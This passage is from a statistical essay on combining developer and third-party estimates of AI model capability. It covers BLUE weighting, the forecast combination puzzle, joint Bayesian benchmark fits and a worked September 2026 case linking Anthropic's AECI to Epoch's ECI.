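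Nisius prefers to check that the estimates are compatible, keep only the sources that add something, and then vary the correlations and standard errors for one cause of error at a time. He judges a source by how much it improves on the most precise estimate, and gives 1% as an example of a threshold. He applied this to twelve measurements of the mass of the top quark and found that five were enough. Dropping the other seven changed the result by 0.02 units, compared with a standard error of about 0.9. Lowering the correlation of each shared error to zero in turn changed the result by 0.26 units in total, and nearly all of that change came from a single cause.

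By the same test, the external estimate of 160 isn't worth including if the correlation lies between about 0.55 and 0.76. The analyst would gain less than 1% in precision and would have to justify a value for the correlation.

### When the standard errors are estimates too

Even with the right correlation, BLUE can be biased if the standard errors depend on the measured values. In a deliberately absurd example from Lyons and Chapon, a detector counts 100 particles in one week and 1 in the next. Inverse-variance weighting gives an average of about 2 a week instead of 50.5.

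Lista (2014), in *The bias of the unbiased estimator*, examined the size of the bias in less extreme cases by simulating pairs of measurements whose true value was 1. Each measurement's error had a fixed part and a part proportional to the measured value. He drew 500,000 random combinations of error sizes and correlations, then simulated 500,000 pairs for each. He combined every pair once with ordinary BLUE and once with the iterative version, which recalculates the standard errors.

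When the proportional parts were below 20%, the bias of ordinary BLUE ranged from −4% to +10%, though it reached +10% in very few cases. The bias of the iterative version was mostly at most a few percent. When the proportional parts were below 10%, the two versions usually agreed to within 1%. With much larger errors, ordinary BLUE often gave answers about 20% too low. The correlation had less effect on the bias unless it was very high.

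This problem has little effect on a capability index, because a standard error of 2 points doesn't grow much with the score. It matters more for time horizons, whose errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. Suppose one evaluator estimates 10 hours and another 20, both with a standard error of 50% and independent errors. Ordinary BLUE uses standard errors of 5 and 10 hours and gives 12 hours. The iterative version gives 15, and combining the logarithms gives 14.1. Lista found that the iterative version was occasionally more biased than ordinary BLUE when the proportional errors were very large, so logarithms are the better choice here.

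### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have been estimating weights for combined forecasts since at least 1969, when Bates and Granger proposed combining two forecasts with the weights that minimise the variance of the error, as BLUE does. Combined forecasts have often beaten individual ones since then, but the optimal weights have done less well than theory predicted. Stock and Watson compared 49 ways of forecasting a large number of US economic series and found that taking the mean or median of the forecasts worked best. In 2004 they named this the "forecast combination puzzle". *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that the best schemes in their comparison were often those that adapted little or not at all to the data.

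*A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes the puzzle to error in estimating the weights from a limited number of past forecasts. It supports this with a small simulation and a re-examination of one of Stock and Watson's studies. When the best weights are close to equal, estimating them can only add noise. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* quotes Smith and Wallis's conclusion that this effect is "not large" but still explains the puzzle.

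Even a small error in estimating the weights can cancel the gain from optimizing them, because the possible gain is also small. *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes work by Elliott, who calculated the most that optimal weights could gain over equal ones and found that it was often too little to make up for the estimation error. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), estimated weights are often further from the best weights than equal weights are.

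The cost is easy to calculate for two unbiased sources with normal errors. If the analyst estimates the weights by least squares from the errors on n past models, the variance of the combination rises by

σ²(BLUE) / (n − 2)

In the running example with a correlation of 0.5, estimating the weights from eight past models raises the variance from 3.86 to 4.5, and the standard error from 1.96 to 2.12. That standard error is lower than with equal weights (2.18) but higher than with the developer's estimate alone. For the same correlation, the next table shows how many past models the analyst would need for estimated weights to be more accurate than both alternatives.

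| Larger standard error ÷ smaller | To beat equal weights | To beat the more precise source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 85 | 7 |
| 1.25 | 17 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 30 |
| 2 | 4 | Never |

Estimated weights are worth using only if they beat both equal weights and the better source alone. With eight past models, they don't beat both in any row of the table. Equal weights are already close to optimal when the standard errors are similar, and so is the better source alone when they are very different.

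Smith and Wallis also support the common advice to ignore the covariances when choosing weights. In the example, ignoring them gives a true standard error of 2.01 at a correlation of 0.5, lower than the 2.12 from weights fitted to eight models. This comparison assumes that the analyst knows the standard errors. The analyst still needs the covariance to calculate the error bar.

Estimated weights sometimes beat the simple average. Timmermann, Genre and colleagues tested several schemes, including optimal weights and shrinkage, on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Few beat the simple average for economic growth or unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation. Because the study tested several schemes on three variables, some of that success could be luck. A large sample helps, since the error added by estimating the weights shrinks in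 proportion to 1/(n − 2).

More data helps only if past errors resemble current ones. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* gives sudden changes in the economy as another reason why estimated weights perform badly. This problem is probably worse for capability estimates, because developers and evaluators replace their benchmarks and harnesses every few months. Errors on models from two years ago may be of little use for estimating the correlation today.

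### A decision rule

The rule below is for two bias-corrected estimates that have passed the consistency test. It uses the number of past models with known errors, the ratio of the standard errors and the plausible range of the correlation. If more than one row fits, the first one applies. The thresholds come from the calculations above and are approximate.

| Situation | Weights |
|---|---|
| At least 30 past models (85 if the standard errors are within 10% of each other), tested with similar benchmarks and harnesses | Estimate the weights from past errors, and keep them if they beat both equal weights and the better source on models left out of the fit |
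| Standard errors within about 20% of each other | Equal weights |
| One standard error more than twice the other | The more precise estimate alone, unless the correlation is clearly below 0.3 |
| Plausible correlations all below the turning point | BLUE at the middle of the range |
| Plausible correlations on both sides of the turning point | The more precise estimate alone, with the other as a check |
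| Plausible correlations all above the turning point | The more precise estimate alone, unless someone has identified the shared error and measured its effect on both sides |

Whatever the weights, the published standard error should be the largest they produce across the plausible range of correlations. In the example, equal weights produce a maximum of 2.44, at a correlation of 0.9.

In the running example, with only eight past models, the range for the correlation is −0.3 to 0.9. This includes the turning point of 0.67, so the fifth row applies. The analyst publishes 164 with a standard error of 2.0 and reports the outsider's estimate of 160 beside it. If a list of shared errors narrowed the range to between 0.3 and 0.6, the fourth row would apply, and the estimate would become 163.3 with the same standard error.

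## Fitting all the scores in one model

BLUE takes one estimate from each source and requires the correlation between their errors, which analysts can rarely measure. The alternative is to fit all the individual benchmark scores in one statistical model, recording the AI model, benchmark and tester for each score. Two scores share an error if they come from the same benchmark, the same tester or the same kind of task. Fitting the statistical model estimates how large each of these errors is, so the analyst doesn't have to guess a single correlation between the developer's errors and the third party's.

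This only works if both sides publish their scores. The scores behind the ECI are public, and developers' reports usually include results on well-known tests, so anyone can fit those together. But most of the hundreds of benchmarks in the AECI are internal, so only Anthropic can include them.

Anthropic could solve this without revealing any questions by publishing each score under a code name with a label such as "coding" or "biology". It could also publish a capability estimate based only on its internal tests, which an analyst could add to the public data without counting any public score twice. Until then, an outsider can fit the public scores jointly and use BLUE to combine the result with the AECI.

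### How Epoch's fit works

Epoch AI uses a beta distribution to describe how real scores scatter around the item response curve:

score ~ Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν), with ν = (1 − 4σ²) / (4σ²)

Here μ is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's noise level. A beta distribution covers only values between 0 and 1, which rules out impossible scores such as 104%. Its standard deviation is σ when the expected score is 50%, and shrinks towards either end. If σ is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% and 4.4 points at 95%. It can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch changes those scores to 0.001 and 0.999.

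Each benchmark has its own noise level. If most models score close to the curve on one benchmark and far from it on another, the fit relies more on the first. The earlier version of the index used least squares, which penalises a miss of 5 points equally on every benchmark.

Epoch adjusts scores for guessing and known faults in the questions before applying its rule that a model needs four scores between 0.1 and 0.9. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%, that range corresponds to raw scores from 32.5% to 92.5%, so the 96% that CAISI measured for GPT-5.5 would not count towards the four. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including those near 0 or 1.

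A Bayesian fit also needs priors, which describe what values are plausible before anyone looks at the data.

| Quantity | Prior | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and difficulty | Uniform from −50 to 50 on a raw scale | Very little, because the range is so wide |
| Slope | Log-normal around 1 | Keeps the slope near the typical value if a benchmark has few scores |
| Noise level | Log-normal around a typical value, and below 0.5 | Does the same for the noise |
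| Typical noise level | Log-normal with a median of 0.1 | Puts 95% of the probability between about 0.04 and 0.27 |
| Spread of the slopes and of the noise levels | Log-normal with a median of 0.5 for each | At 0.5, puts 95% of benchmarks within a factor of 2.7 of the typical value |

Epoch fits the statistical model on the raw scale, then uses two anchor models to convert the results to the ECI scale. The fit doesn't use release dates, developers' names or computing power. It therefore doesn't assume that a new model will beat its predecessor, but it also can't account for two scores coming from the same tester.

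The output is a few thousand sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, each a plausible explanation of the data. Subtracting one model's capability from another's within each set gives the gap between them and cancels the errors they share, such as a mistake in the difficulty of a benchmark used to test both. The two models' published intervals don't contain enough information to do this.

### Which benchmarks matter most

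If the slope, difficulty and noise are known, the information that one score gives about a model's capability is roughly

α²μ(1 − μ) / (4σ²)

This is the earlier formula for the error from one benchmark, squared and inverted, and the information from separate benchmarks adds up. It rises with the square of the slope. If a model scores 50% on both ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) and WeirdML (slope 0.08), and both have the same noise, ARC-AGI gives about seven times as much information. Halving a benchmark's noise quadruples its information. (The formula is less accurate near 0% and 100%, where the beta distribution is very lopsided.)

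Under the same formula, saturated benchmarks carry little weight because their scores barely change as capability rises. On ARC-AGI (difficulty 145.4), raising a model's capability from 165 to 170 raises its expected score only from 98.4% to 99.4%. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 165, it would raise the score from 50% to 74%.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that harder benchmarks give more information about general capability. This is true for the best models, but a weak model scores near zero on the hardest tests, where the curve is also flat. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of very new benchmarks, because few models do well on them at first. The fit may then also overestimate the capability of the first model to do well on one.

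### Anthropic's version

The AECI is already fitted jointly to developer and third-party scores. Anthropic combines its internal results with Epoch's public data in one dataset, so all the benchmarks share one difficulty scale. Most of the roughly 300 models come from Epoch's data, but most of the scores for a Claude model probably come from Anthropic's own tests, and the outside data mainly help to set the scale.

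Anthropic copied Epoch's code in April 2026, before Epoch published its report on the Bayesian version in November, so the AECI probably began with least squares and no separate noise levels. This would explain why Anthropic gets its error bars by refitting on random subsets of benchmarks, while Epoch gets them directly from the fit.

Each refit shifts the scores of older AI models, so Anthropic checked its trend by refitting the whole statistical model at each past release date, using only the data available then.

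The AECI counts each configuration of a model separately, but two configurations of the same model have much in common, so they provide less information about a benchmark's difficulty than two unrelated models would. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, call this pseudo-replication. They found it on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models where many entries are slightly altered copies of a few originals. Treating the copies as independent makes the results look too precise and skews them towards the largest model families.

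### Counting the same error twice

Epoch's likelihood has no term for who ran the test or for a family of related benchmarks, so it treats a model's departures from the curves as independent. If a developer's run were added to an outsider's run of the same benchmark, the two would count as separate evidence.

Suppose each run has a shared error with a standard deviation of 3 points, because the benchmark happens to suit the model, and a separate error of 1 point. Each run has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10. Averaging the two halves only the separate part:

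√(9 + 1/2) = 3.08

The independence assumption halves the whole variance and gives √(10/2) = 2.24.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by keeping only one score for each model on each benchmark. If a model has scores on both the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath, the fit uses only the corrected score. But the list of benchmarks still includes pairs of closely related tests, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, or OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. A model that is unusually good at one will often be unusually good at the other.

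Several recent studies have found that benchmarks overlap a great deal. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates that the six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard contain only about 1.7 independent signals. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 591 models in which a single factor explained 85% of the variance across 12 benchmarks.

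Better models tend to do better on every test. The capability term in Epoch's likelihood already accounts for that, so these results don't show that the likelihood is wrong. It is wrong only if scores remain related after subtracting what each model's capability predicts.

Hardy and colleagues tested this on individual questions, using more than 4,000 models. A fit with one general ability had an average error of 0.23 on answers left out of the fit, with each answer scored 0 or 1. Adding a separate ability for each of the six benchmarks reduced the error to 0.21. The improvement is small, but it suggests that models have strengths on particular benchmarks that general ability doesn't explain. Some of the remaining errors were correlated under every structure the researchers tried.

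*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found almost no correlated errors between questions within a single benchmark. On HellaSwag, the average correlation was 0.004, and only 1% of pairs exceeded 0.2. The two studies seem to disagree, but both can be right. If a harness or a leaked answer key raises a model's results on a whole benchmark, the increase will look like ability in a check within that benchmark.

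### Adding the missing effects

The remedy is to give each kind of shared error its own term:

log-odds of the expected score = α(C + f + g + u − D)

C is the model's capability, and α and D are the benchmark's slope and difficulty, as before. The three new terms are also in ECI points. Each follows a normal distribution around zero, and the fit estimates its spread. The beta noise then accounts only for what changes from run to run.

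| Term | What it represents | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| f, the family effect | The model is better at software, say, than its capability predicts | Several benchmarks in each family, taken by many of the same models |
| g, the model-by-benchmark effect | One benchmark happens to suit the model, whoever runs it | Repeated runs of the same model on the same benchmark, preferably by different testers |
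| u, the source effect | One tester's set-up raises or lowers the model's scores on many benchmarks | Many models that both the developer and outsiders have tested on the same benchmarks |

Current public data meet these needs poorly. Keeping one score per benchmark prevents double counting, but it removes the repeated runs needed to separate the model-by-benchmark effect from ordinary noise. An analyst has to add the developer's and third party's scores back as separate entries.

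The source effect is even harder to estimate, because Epoch generally takes all the scores on one benchmark from one kind of source, such as developers for GSM8K. If every developer inflated its GSM8K score by the same amount, the benchmark would look slightly easier in the fit, and no model's estimated capability would change. These estimates would be wrong only if some developers inflated their scores more than others, and we couldn't detect this without third-party scores on the same benchmark.

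Hardy and colleagues found that information about contributors explained about 9% of the variance in leaderboard scores, more than a model's architecture did. This figure does not isolate the source effect. The contributors are the people who submitted the models, so it also includes real differences in how they trained them.

Family effects can be estimated only if many models have taken the same tests. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), a study of tests for robots and other systems that act in the physical world, found published scores too sparse to measure how benchmarks vary together, so it ran the missing evaluations, which added 159 results.

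With only one developer and one outsider, the data can't determine the spread of the source effect, because two sources give only one difference. The spread has to come from a prior based on matched pairs for other AI models. The same pairs can show whether developers' scores are too high on average. Any average excess belongs in the statistical model as a fixed correction, because the source effect averages zero.

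### Why this gives the BLUE weights

Suppose the slopes and difficulties are known, each score converts to an estimate of the model's capability, and all the errors are normal. The covariance of any two errors is then the sum of the variances of the effects they share, which gives the error covariance matrix, Σ. If Σ is known and the prior is flat, the posterior mean is the best linear unbiased estimate (BLUE), so the joint fit gives every score its BLUE weight.

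In this example, a developer runs benchmark A and an outsider runs both A and B. The model-by-benchmark effect has a variance of 9, and the source effect and run-to-run noise each have a variance of 1, so each score has a total variance of 11. The two scores on A have a covariance of 9, and the outsider's two scores have a covariance of 1. The table shows the weights from a fit that treats the scores as independent, one that includes only the model-by-benchmark effect, and one that also includes the source effect.

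| | Independent | Benchmark effect | Both effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's score on A | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Outsider's score on A | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Outsider's score on B | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Reported standard error | 1.91 | 2.29 | 2.33 |
| Actual standard error | 2.43 | 2.34 | 2.33 |

The outsider's score on A gets the lowest weight in the full model because it shares a benchmark with one score and a tester with the other. The better weights make the combined estimate only slightly more precise. The greater benefit is an accurate standard error, since the fit that assumes independence gives one about a fifth too small.

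Combining two summary figures would have worked nearly as well here. If the outsider published only the average of its two scores, BLUE would give the developer's figure a weight of 0.19, and the combined estimate would have a standard error of 2.39, compared with 2.33 for the joint fit. But BLUE requires the covariance of the two summaries, which is 4.5 here, and an analyst would struggle to work that out without the individual scores or at least a list of the tests they came from.

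The real curve isn't a straight line, so the weights in a full fit depend on the model's capability as well as on Σ. The same benchmark may get a large weight for one model and almost none for another.

### One capability or several

Epoch's index assumes a single number can describe a model's capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tested this by looking for the weighted sums of benchmark scores that best explain how models differ. The best one generally gives benchmarks positive weights and explains about half the variance. The next is only borderline significant. Models score higher on it if they are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Claude.

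Many models lacked some scores, and the analysis filled each gap using the five most similar models. Filling the gaps this way probably made the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

To measure such differences, Epoch also calculates an index for each domain. It keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in that domain (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*). A model with a Math-ECI of 160 does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. A domain score can be based on only two benchmarks, so some of these scores are noisy.

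By this measure, Claude models have consistently done better at software than their general score predicts, and worse at mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). The gap in mathematics may be closing, since it was under one point for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. For September 2026, Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, the profile page of the researcher who leads work on the index, gives these figures for two newer models:

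| Model | General ECI | Software | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 | Not given |

Astra is two points ahead overall but three points behind at software. An evaluator that used only software tests would therefore disagree with one that used the full range about which model was better, even if neither had made a mistake.

The same happens with estimates of a single AI model. Suppose a developer's index consists of 70% software tests and 30% mathematics tests, while an outsider's has the opposite mix. If each index is a weighted average of the domain scores, Astra would get 165.8 from the developer and 168.2 from the outsider, a gap of about two months of progress at Epoch's rate. A statistical model with a single capability would treat this gap as error, which an analyst might try to correct as bias, while one with family effects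 would attribute it to the mix of tests.

A model without family effects gives the most influence to the domain with the most benchmarks. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* warns that averaging overlapping tests gives too much weight to whatever they measure repeatedly. Suppose Astra takes five software tests, which average 164, and one mathematics test, which gives 170. Each result has a family error of 3 points, shared by tests in the same domain, and a separate error of 4 points. If all six results are treated as independent, software gets 83% of the weight and the estimate is 165.0. Including the family effect reduces software's weight to 67% and raises the estimate to 166.0. If general capability means equal parts of software and mathematics, the estimate should be near 167. The data can't determine this mix, so the analyst has to state it as part of the target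 capability and weight the domain estimates to match.

One can also infer the domains from the data. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) did this with 60 models and 44 benchmarks, and found a small number of skills that explained most of the results. For the ECI, *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human* (2026) replaced the single capability with four, and predicted left-out scores much better. But the fit also included human test-takers, who do much better than models on some puzzles and much worse on some science questions. Much of the improvement may come from separating humans from models.

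The four-axis fit also had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-takers and benchmarks. Without extra assumptions, such as experts being at least as good as average people at every skill, repeated runs produced different sets of skills. Even with those assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently, though the results for the newest models stayed the same. With data this sparse, it is safer to label the families in advance, as Epoch does with software and mathematics, and estimate only how far each model differs from its general level.

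## A worked case: Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5.1 at 161.98 on the AECI, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. Epoch AI's September figure for Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, was about 165 on the ECI. The unweighted average of the two figures is 163.5. They are about 3 points apart, probably mostly because the scales differ.

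### The target

The quantity to estimate is the underlying model's general capability at its best settings, on Epoch's scale. The developer and the third party both estimate roughly this, since both use each model's best results.

The safeguards match less closely. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes flagged cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Epoch's list of benchmarks includes ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic ran ExploitBench on Mythos 5.1 with all safeguards off, and warns that its results may not be comparable with public leaderboard entries. If Epoch's figure includes an ExploitBench run on Fable 5.1, that score mostly reflects Opus 4.8's ability, and the ECI will be a little too low for the underlying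 model.

### Linking the scales

All the Epoch values should come from one edition of its table, because Epoch AI's refits, like Anthropic's, can shift older scores. For example, Epoch's profile page for Alexander Barry lists Fable 5.1 at 164. If the Fable 5 score comes from another edition, the gap between the two scores could be due to a refit rather than a difference in capability.

The obvious linking model is the previous generation, which Anthropic also released in two forms. Mythos 5 has an AECI of 159.46 and Fable 5 has an ECI of about 162.5, so the offset is about 3.0. Adding this offset to 161.98 puts Mythos 5.1 at 165.0 and almost eliminates the disagreement with Epoch.

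One linking model is weak evidence of the offset's size, though. The published interval for Mythos 5 implies a standard error of 2.3 points, and Epoch's standard error for Fable 5 is probably about 1.8. The offset between the two estimates then has a standard error nearly as large as the offset itself, at 2 to 3 points depending on how closely the two errors are correlated.

Two more models have values on both scales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the shared anchor, is at 130 on each. Claude Opus 5 has an AECI of 160.73 and had an ECI of 161.59 at the start of September, an offset of only 0.9, though a later refit could have moved the ECI value slightly. The indices also rank the newer pair differently. Opus 5 is 1.3 points above Mythos 5 on the AECI but 0.9 points below Fable 5 on the ECI.

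| Link | Mythos 5.1 on Epoch's scale |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 only | 165.0 |
| Opus 5 only | 162.8 |
| Line through the Sonnet anchor, fitted to both newer models | 164.0 |

The calculation below uses 164.0, the value from the fitted line, which has a slope of 1.064 and leaves out Mythos 5.1. The first row is arguably more reliable because its two figures differ in safeguards in the same way as the two being combined. But Anthropic adjusted the safeguards between generations so that Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, and the AECI scores for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 use different numbers of benchmarks (97 and 46).

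That leaves a gap of about 1 point between the sources, which needs no further correction for overstatement by the developer. If Anthropic's tests score recent Claude models too favorably compared with Epoch's, the line has already removed the average effect, and subtracting a typical gap estimated from matched pairs would remove it twice. Any bias that Epoch shares with Anthropic remains.

### Standard errors and a range for the correlation

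Anthropic's interval is 10.8 points wide, which gives a standard error of 10.8 / 3.92, or about 2.8 points. If Anthropic did not correct for refitting on 80% subsets, the standard error is about 5.5 points. Multiplying these by the line's slope gives 2.9 and 5.9 points on Epoch's scale.

The link adds a standard error of 1.2 points by the usual formula for a line, but that estimate is very rough because it is based on the scatter of two models, so 1.5 is safer. The converted AECI has a standard error of √(2.9² + 1.5²), or 3.3 points, as published, and 6.1 points with the subsampling correction.

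The example uses an assumed standard error of 2.0 for Epoch's figure. This is slightly more than the 1.8 for Opus 5, because a newly released model usually has fewer scores.

The published AECI intervals also suggest that benchmarks contribute unequally to the score. Mythos 5 has about twice as many benchmarks as Mythos 5.1. If all the tests were equally informative, Mythos 5's standard error would be about 31% smaller than Mythos 5.1's, but it is only 15% smaller. Many of the extra tests may be too easy to add much information about a model at this level. In that case, a fairly small number of hard tests largely determines the score, and overlap with Epoch on those tests matters more than a simple count of shared tests would suggest.

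At least five tests appear in both Anthropic's report on the model and Epoch AI's list: Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSWE, FrontierCode, OSWorld 2.0 and ExploitBench. Both also include some version of ARC-AGI, GDPval and Terminal-Bench. Anthropic does not name the 46 benchmarks in the AECI score, so the score's actual overlap with Epoch AI's list could be smaller or larger.

If five to eight of them are shared and Epoch's figure uses about 12 tests, the overlap formula gives a correlation of 0.2 to 0.35. If errors on different benchmarks also have a correlation of 0.1, this rises to between 0.75 and 0.8. The link raises it slightly more because it uses Epoch's values for two other Claude models, so an error that affects all of Epoch's recent Claude scores would also enter the converted AECI. Correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 cover most of the plausible range.

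### The combined estimate

With 164.0 from Anthropic and 165 from Epoch, the BLUE formula gives these results.

| AECI standard error | Correlation (ρ) | AECI weight | Combined estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published (3.3) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 164.8 | 1.88 |
| As published (3.3) | 0.5 | 0.08 | 164.9 | 1.99 |
| As published (3.3) | 0.75 | −0.19 | 165.2 | 1.95 |
| Corrected (6.1) | 0.25 | 0.03 | 165.0 | 1.99 |
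| Corrected (6.1) | 0.5 | −0.07 | 165.1 | 1.96 |
| Corrected (6.1) | 0.75 | −0.22 | 165.2 | 1.69 |

Anthropic's weight ranges from a fifth to less than minus a fifth across the table, but the combined estimate changes by only 0.4 points because the two estimates nearly agree. The standard error changes proportionally more, from 1.69 to 1.99. Its lowest value is the least trustworthy because it depends on a negative weight, and nobody has identified a shared error that affects the AECI so much more strongly than the ECI.

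Under the decision rule, the analyst should publish Epoch's 165 with a standard error of 2.0 (a 95% interval of about 161 to 169) and report the converted 164.0 as a check. The rule gives this answer for both versions of Anthropic's error. With the published error, the AECI's weight reaches zero at a correlation of 0.61, which is inside the plausible range. With the corrected error, one standard error is three times the other.

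The two figures pass the consistency test, since the 1-point gap is less than half its standard error at every correlation in the table. But passing means little here, because the original 3-point gap, before linking, would also have passed at a correlation of 0.5, where it is about 1.2 standard errors. An analyst who relied on the test to catch a mismatch of scales would have averaged the two raw figures and published 163.5.

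The conclusion is more sensitive to Epoch's error than to the correlation. If Epoch's interval is much too narrow and the true standard error is 4 points, Anthropic's estimate gets 69% of the weight, assuming the published AECI error and a correlation of 0.5. The combined estimate would still be close, at 164.3, but its standard error would be 3.1.

### Why METR is not a third number

METR's assessment of the same model comes from outside Anthropic, but it lacks the capability score and standard error needed to add it to the error covariance matrix (Σ). METR also did not try to quantify how much Mythos 5.1 speeds up research. It wrote that the model was likely to be more capable than current public models. An analyst could translate that into a score of 163 or 170 with about equal justification, but either number would add the analyst's opinion to the data. Even with a score, the errors would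 covary strongly with those in Anthropic's estimate, because METR relied mainly on scores from Anthropic.

The finding is still useful as a check, because it could have contradicted the estimate. If Mythos 5.1 had done worse than Opus 5 on METR's own tests, an estimate 3 points above Opus 5 would have needed an explanation. Instead, the model generally beat public models on those tests.

METR's report, which Anthropic reproduces, also helps interpret the 165. METR thinks much AI research has sparser and more expensive feedback than evaluations usually provide, and depends more on foresight and on researchers creating their own ways to check progress. Mythos 5.1 is strongest where success is clear and feedback is plentiful. Many benchmarks share these features, so a forecaster who uses the index to predict research ability may overestimate it.

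In CoBench, one of Anthropic's internal tests, a model receives a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages and must find the root cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although it ranks higher on both indices. Anthropic suspects that the lower score is partly an artefact of shorter investigations, and its staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for such work. CoBench may already be part of the AECI, in which case it isn't separate evidence.

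### From points to days

At Epoch's rate of 14 to 15 ECI points a year, one point is about 25 days of progress.

| Quantity | Points | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the six BLUE estimates | 0.4 | 10 |
| Error from averaging the raw figures | 1.5 | 37 |
| Difference between the two single-model links | 2.2 | 55 |
| Standard error of the published estimate | 2.0 | 50 |

The 95% interval extends about 98 days either way, so it covers more than six months. Linking the scales properly matters much more to a forecaster than choosing between correlations of 0.25 and 0.75.

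Epoch's trend line passes through 165.3 on 1 September 2026 and reaches about 170 on 1 January 2027. The estimate of 165 therefore puts the model almost exactly on trend. A forecaster who plotted Anthropic's unconverted 161.98 on the same chart would conclude that the model was about 12 weeks behind trend.

The conversion into days depends on which models the forecast covers. Epoch's rate describes the best models from any company. For Anthropic's own models, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, uses METR's recent trend of 29 AECI points a year. At that rate, a point takes less than 13 days, and the standard error of 2 points corresponds to about 25 days instead of 50. The estimate is no more precise, because the error in points is unchanged.

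### One jump or a steeper slope

Anthropic's trend line had risen steadily until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview was well above it. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was above the old line by about as much as its other recent Mythos models. It concluded that Mythos Preview had probably caused a one-time upward shift in the whole line, and that later models were improving at the old rate.

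This reading can be tested, because the margin above the old line should stay the same after a single jump but grow if the slope is steeper. Dividing 29 points a year by METR's estimated speed-up of 1.9 gives an old rate of about 15. From 7 April to 1 September, the margin should have grown as follows.

| Reading | Growth in the margin |
|---|---|
| One jump, then the old slope | 0 |
| One jump, then 1.63 times the old slope | 3.8 points |
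| A slope 1.9 times as steep | 5.4 points |

The middle row comes from dprkay, who found that a jump followed by a moderate acceleration matches METR's data quite well.

Distinguishing the first row from the third at the 5% level would require the change in the margin to have a standard error below about 2.8 points. That standard error depends on how precisely the index measures Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1, and on how much of the error in the two measurements is shared. The next table assumes equal standard errors for the two models.

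| Estimate used for both models | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| AECI as published (2.8) | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| AECI with the subsampling correction (5.5) | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Combined estimate (2.0) | 2.8 | 1.4 |

A high correlation helps here, because shared errors cancel out of the difference between two models. This may explain why *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), finds that these measurements usually vary much less than the official error bars imply. But if the errors are independent, even the combined estimate is only just precise enough. Anthropic's September reading fitted its released models, but the error bars were too wide to rule out a steeper slope.

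The choice of models was a separate weakness, because a trend drawn through released models can miss progress that the company has already made. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026, the first of them before Mythos 5.1 came out. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support a single step, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out.

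Anthropic changed its mind in November, when its report on the next model, as quoted by thezvi, described the AECI trend as "better modeled by a change of slope than the one-time jump". Anthropic put the new slope at 1.88 times the old one, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of its 100 refits gave a factor of 2 or more. If those refits again used 80% subsets without a correction, the interval should be about twice as wide on a log scale, from roughly 1.3 to 2.6. The wider interval still excludes a return to the old slope, but it extends well below and well above 2, the speed-up at which Anthropic's policy treats progress as dramatically faster.

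Thezvi's account implies that Claude Fable 5.2 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, score nearly five AECI points higher than Mythos 5.1. METR's outside assessment of them gives no index score but describes "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks".

A steeper slope at Anthropic does not mean that the whole industry has sped up equally. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, points out that the late-2025 break in Anthropic's trend also appears in Epoch's ordinary ECI, so it does not depend on internal tests. OpenAI's models had a similar break in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. On this account, each company roughly doubled its pace once, at different times, and Anthropic may have had the same speed-up as OpenAI, only later, rather than one caused by AI accelerating research. Multiplying Epoch's 14 points a year by 1.9 would then count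 the earlier speed-up twice, because Epoch's rate already includes it.

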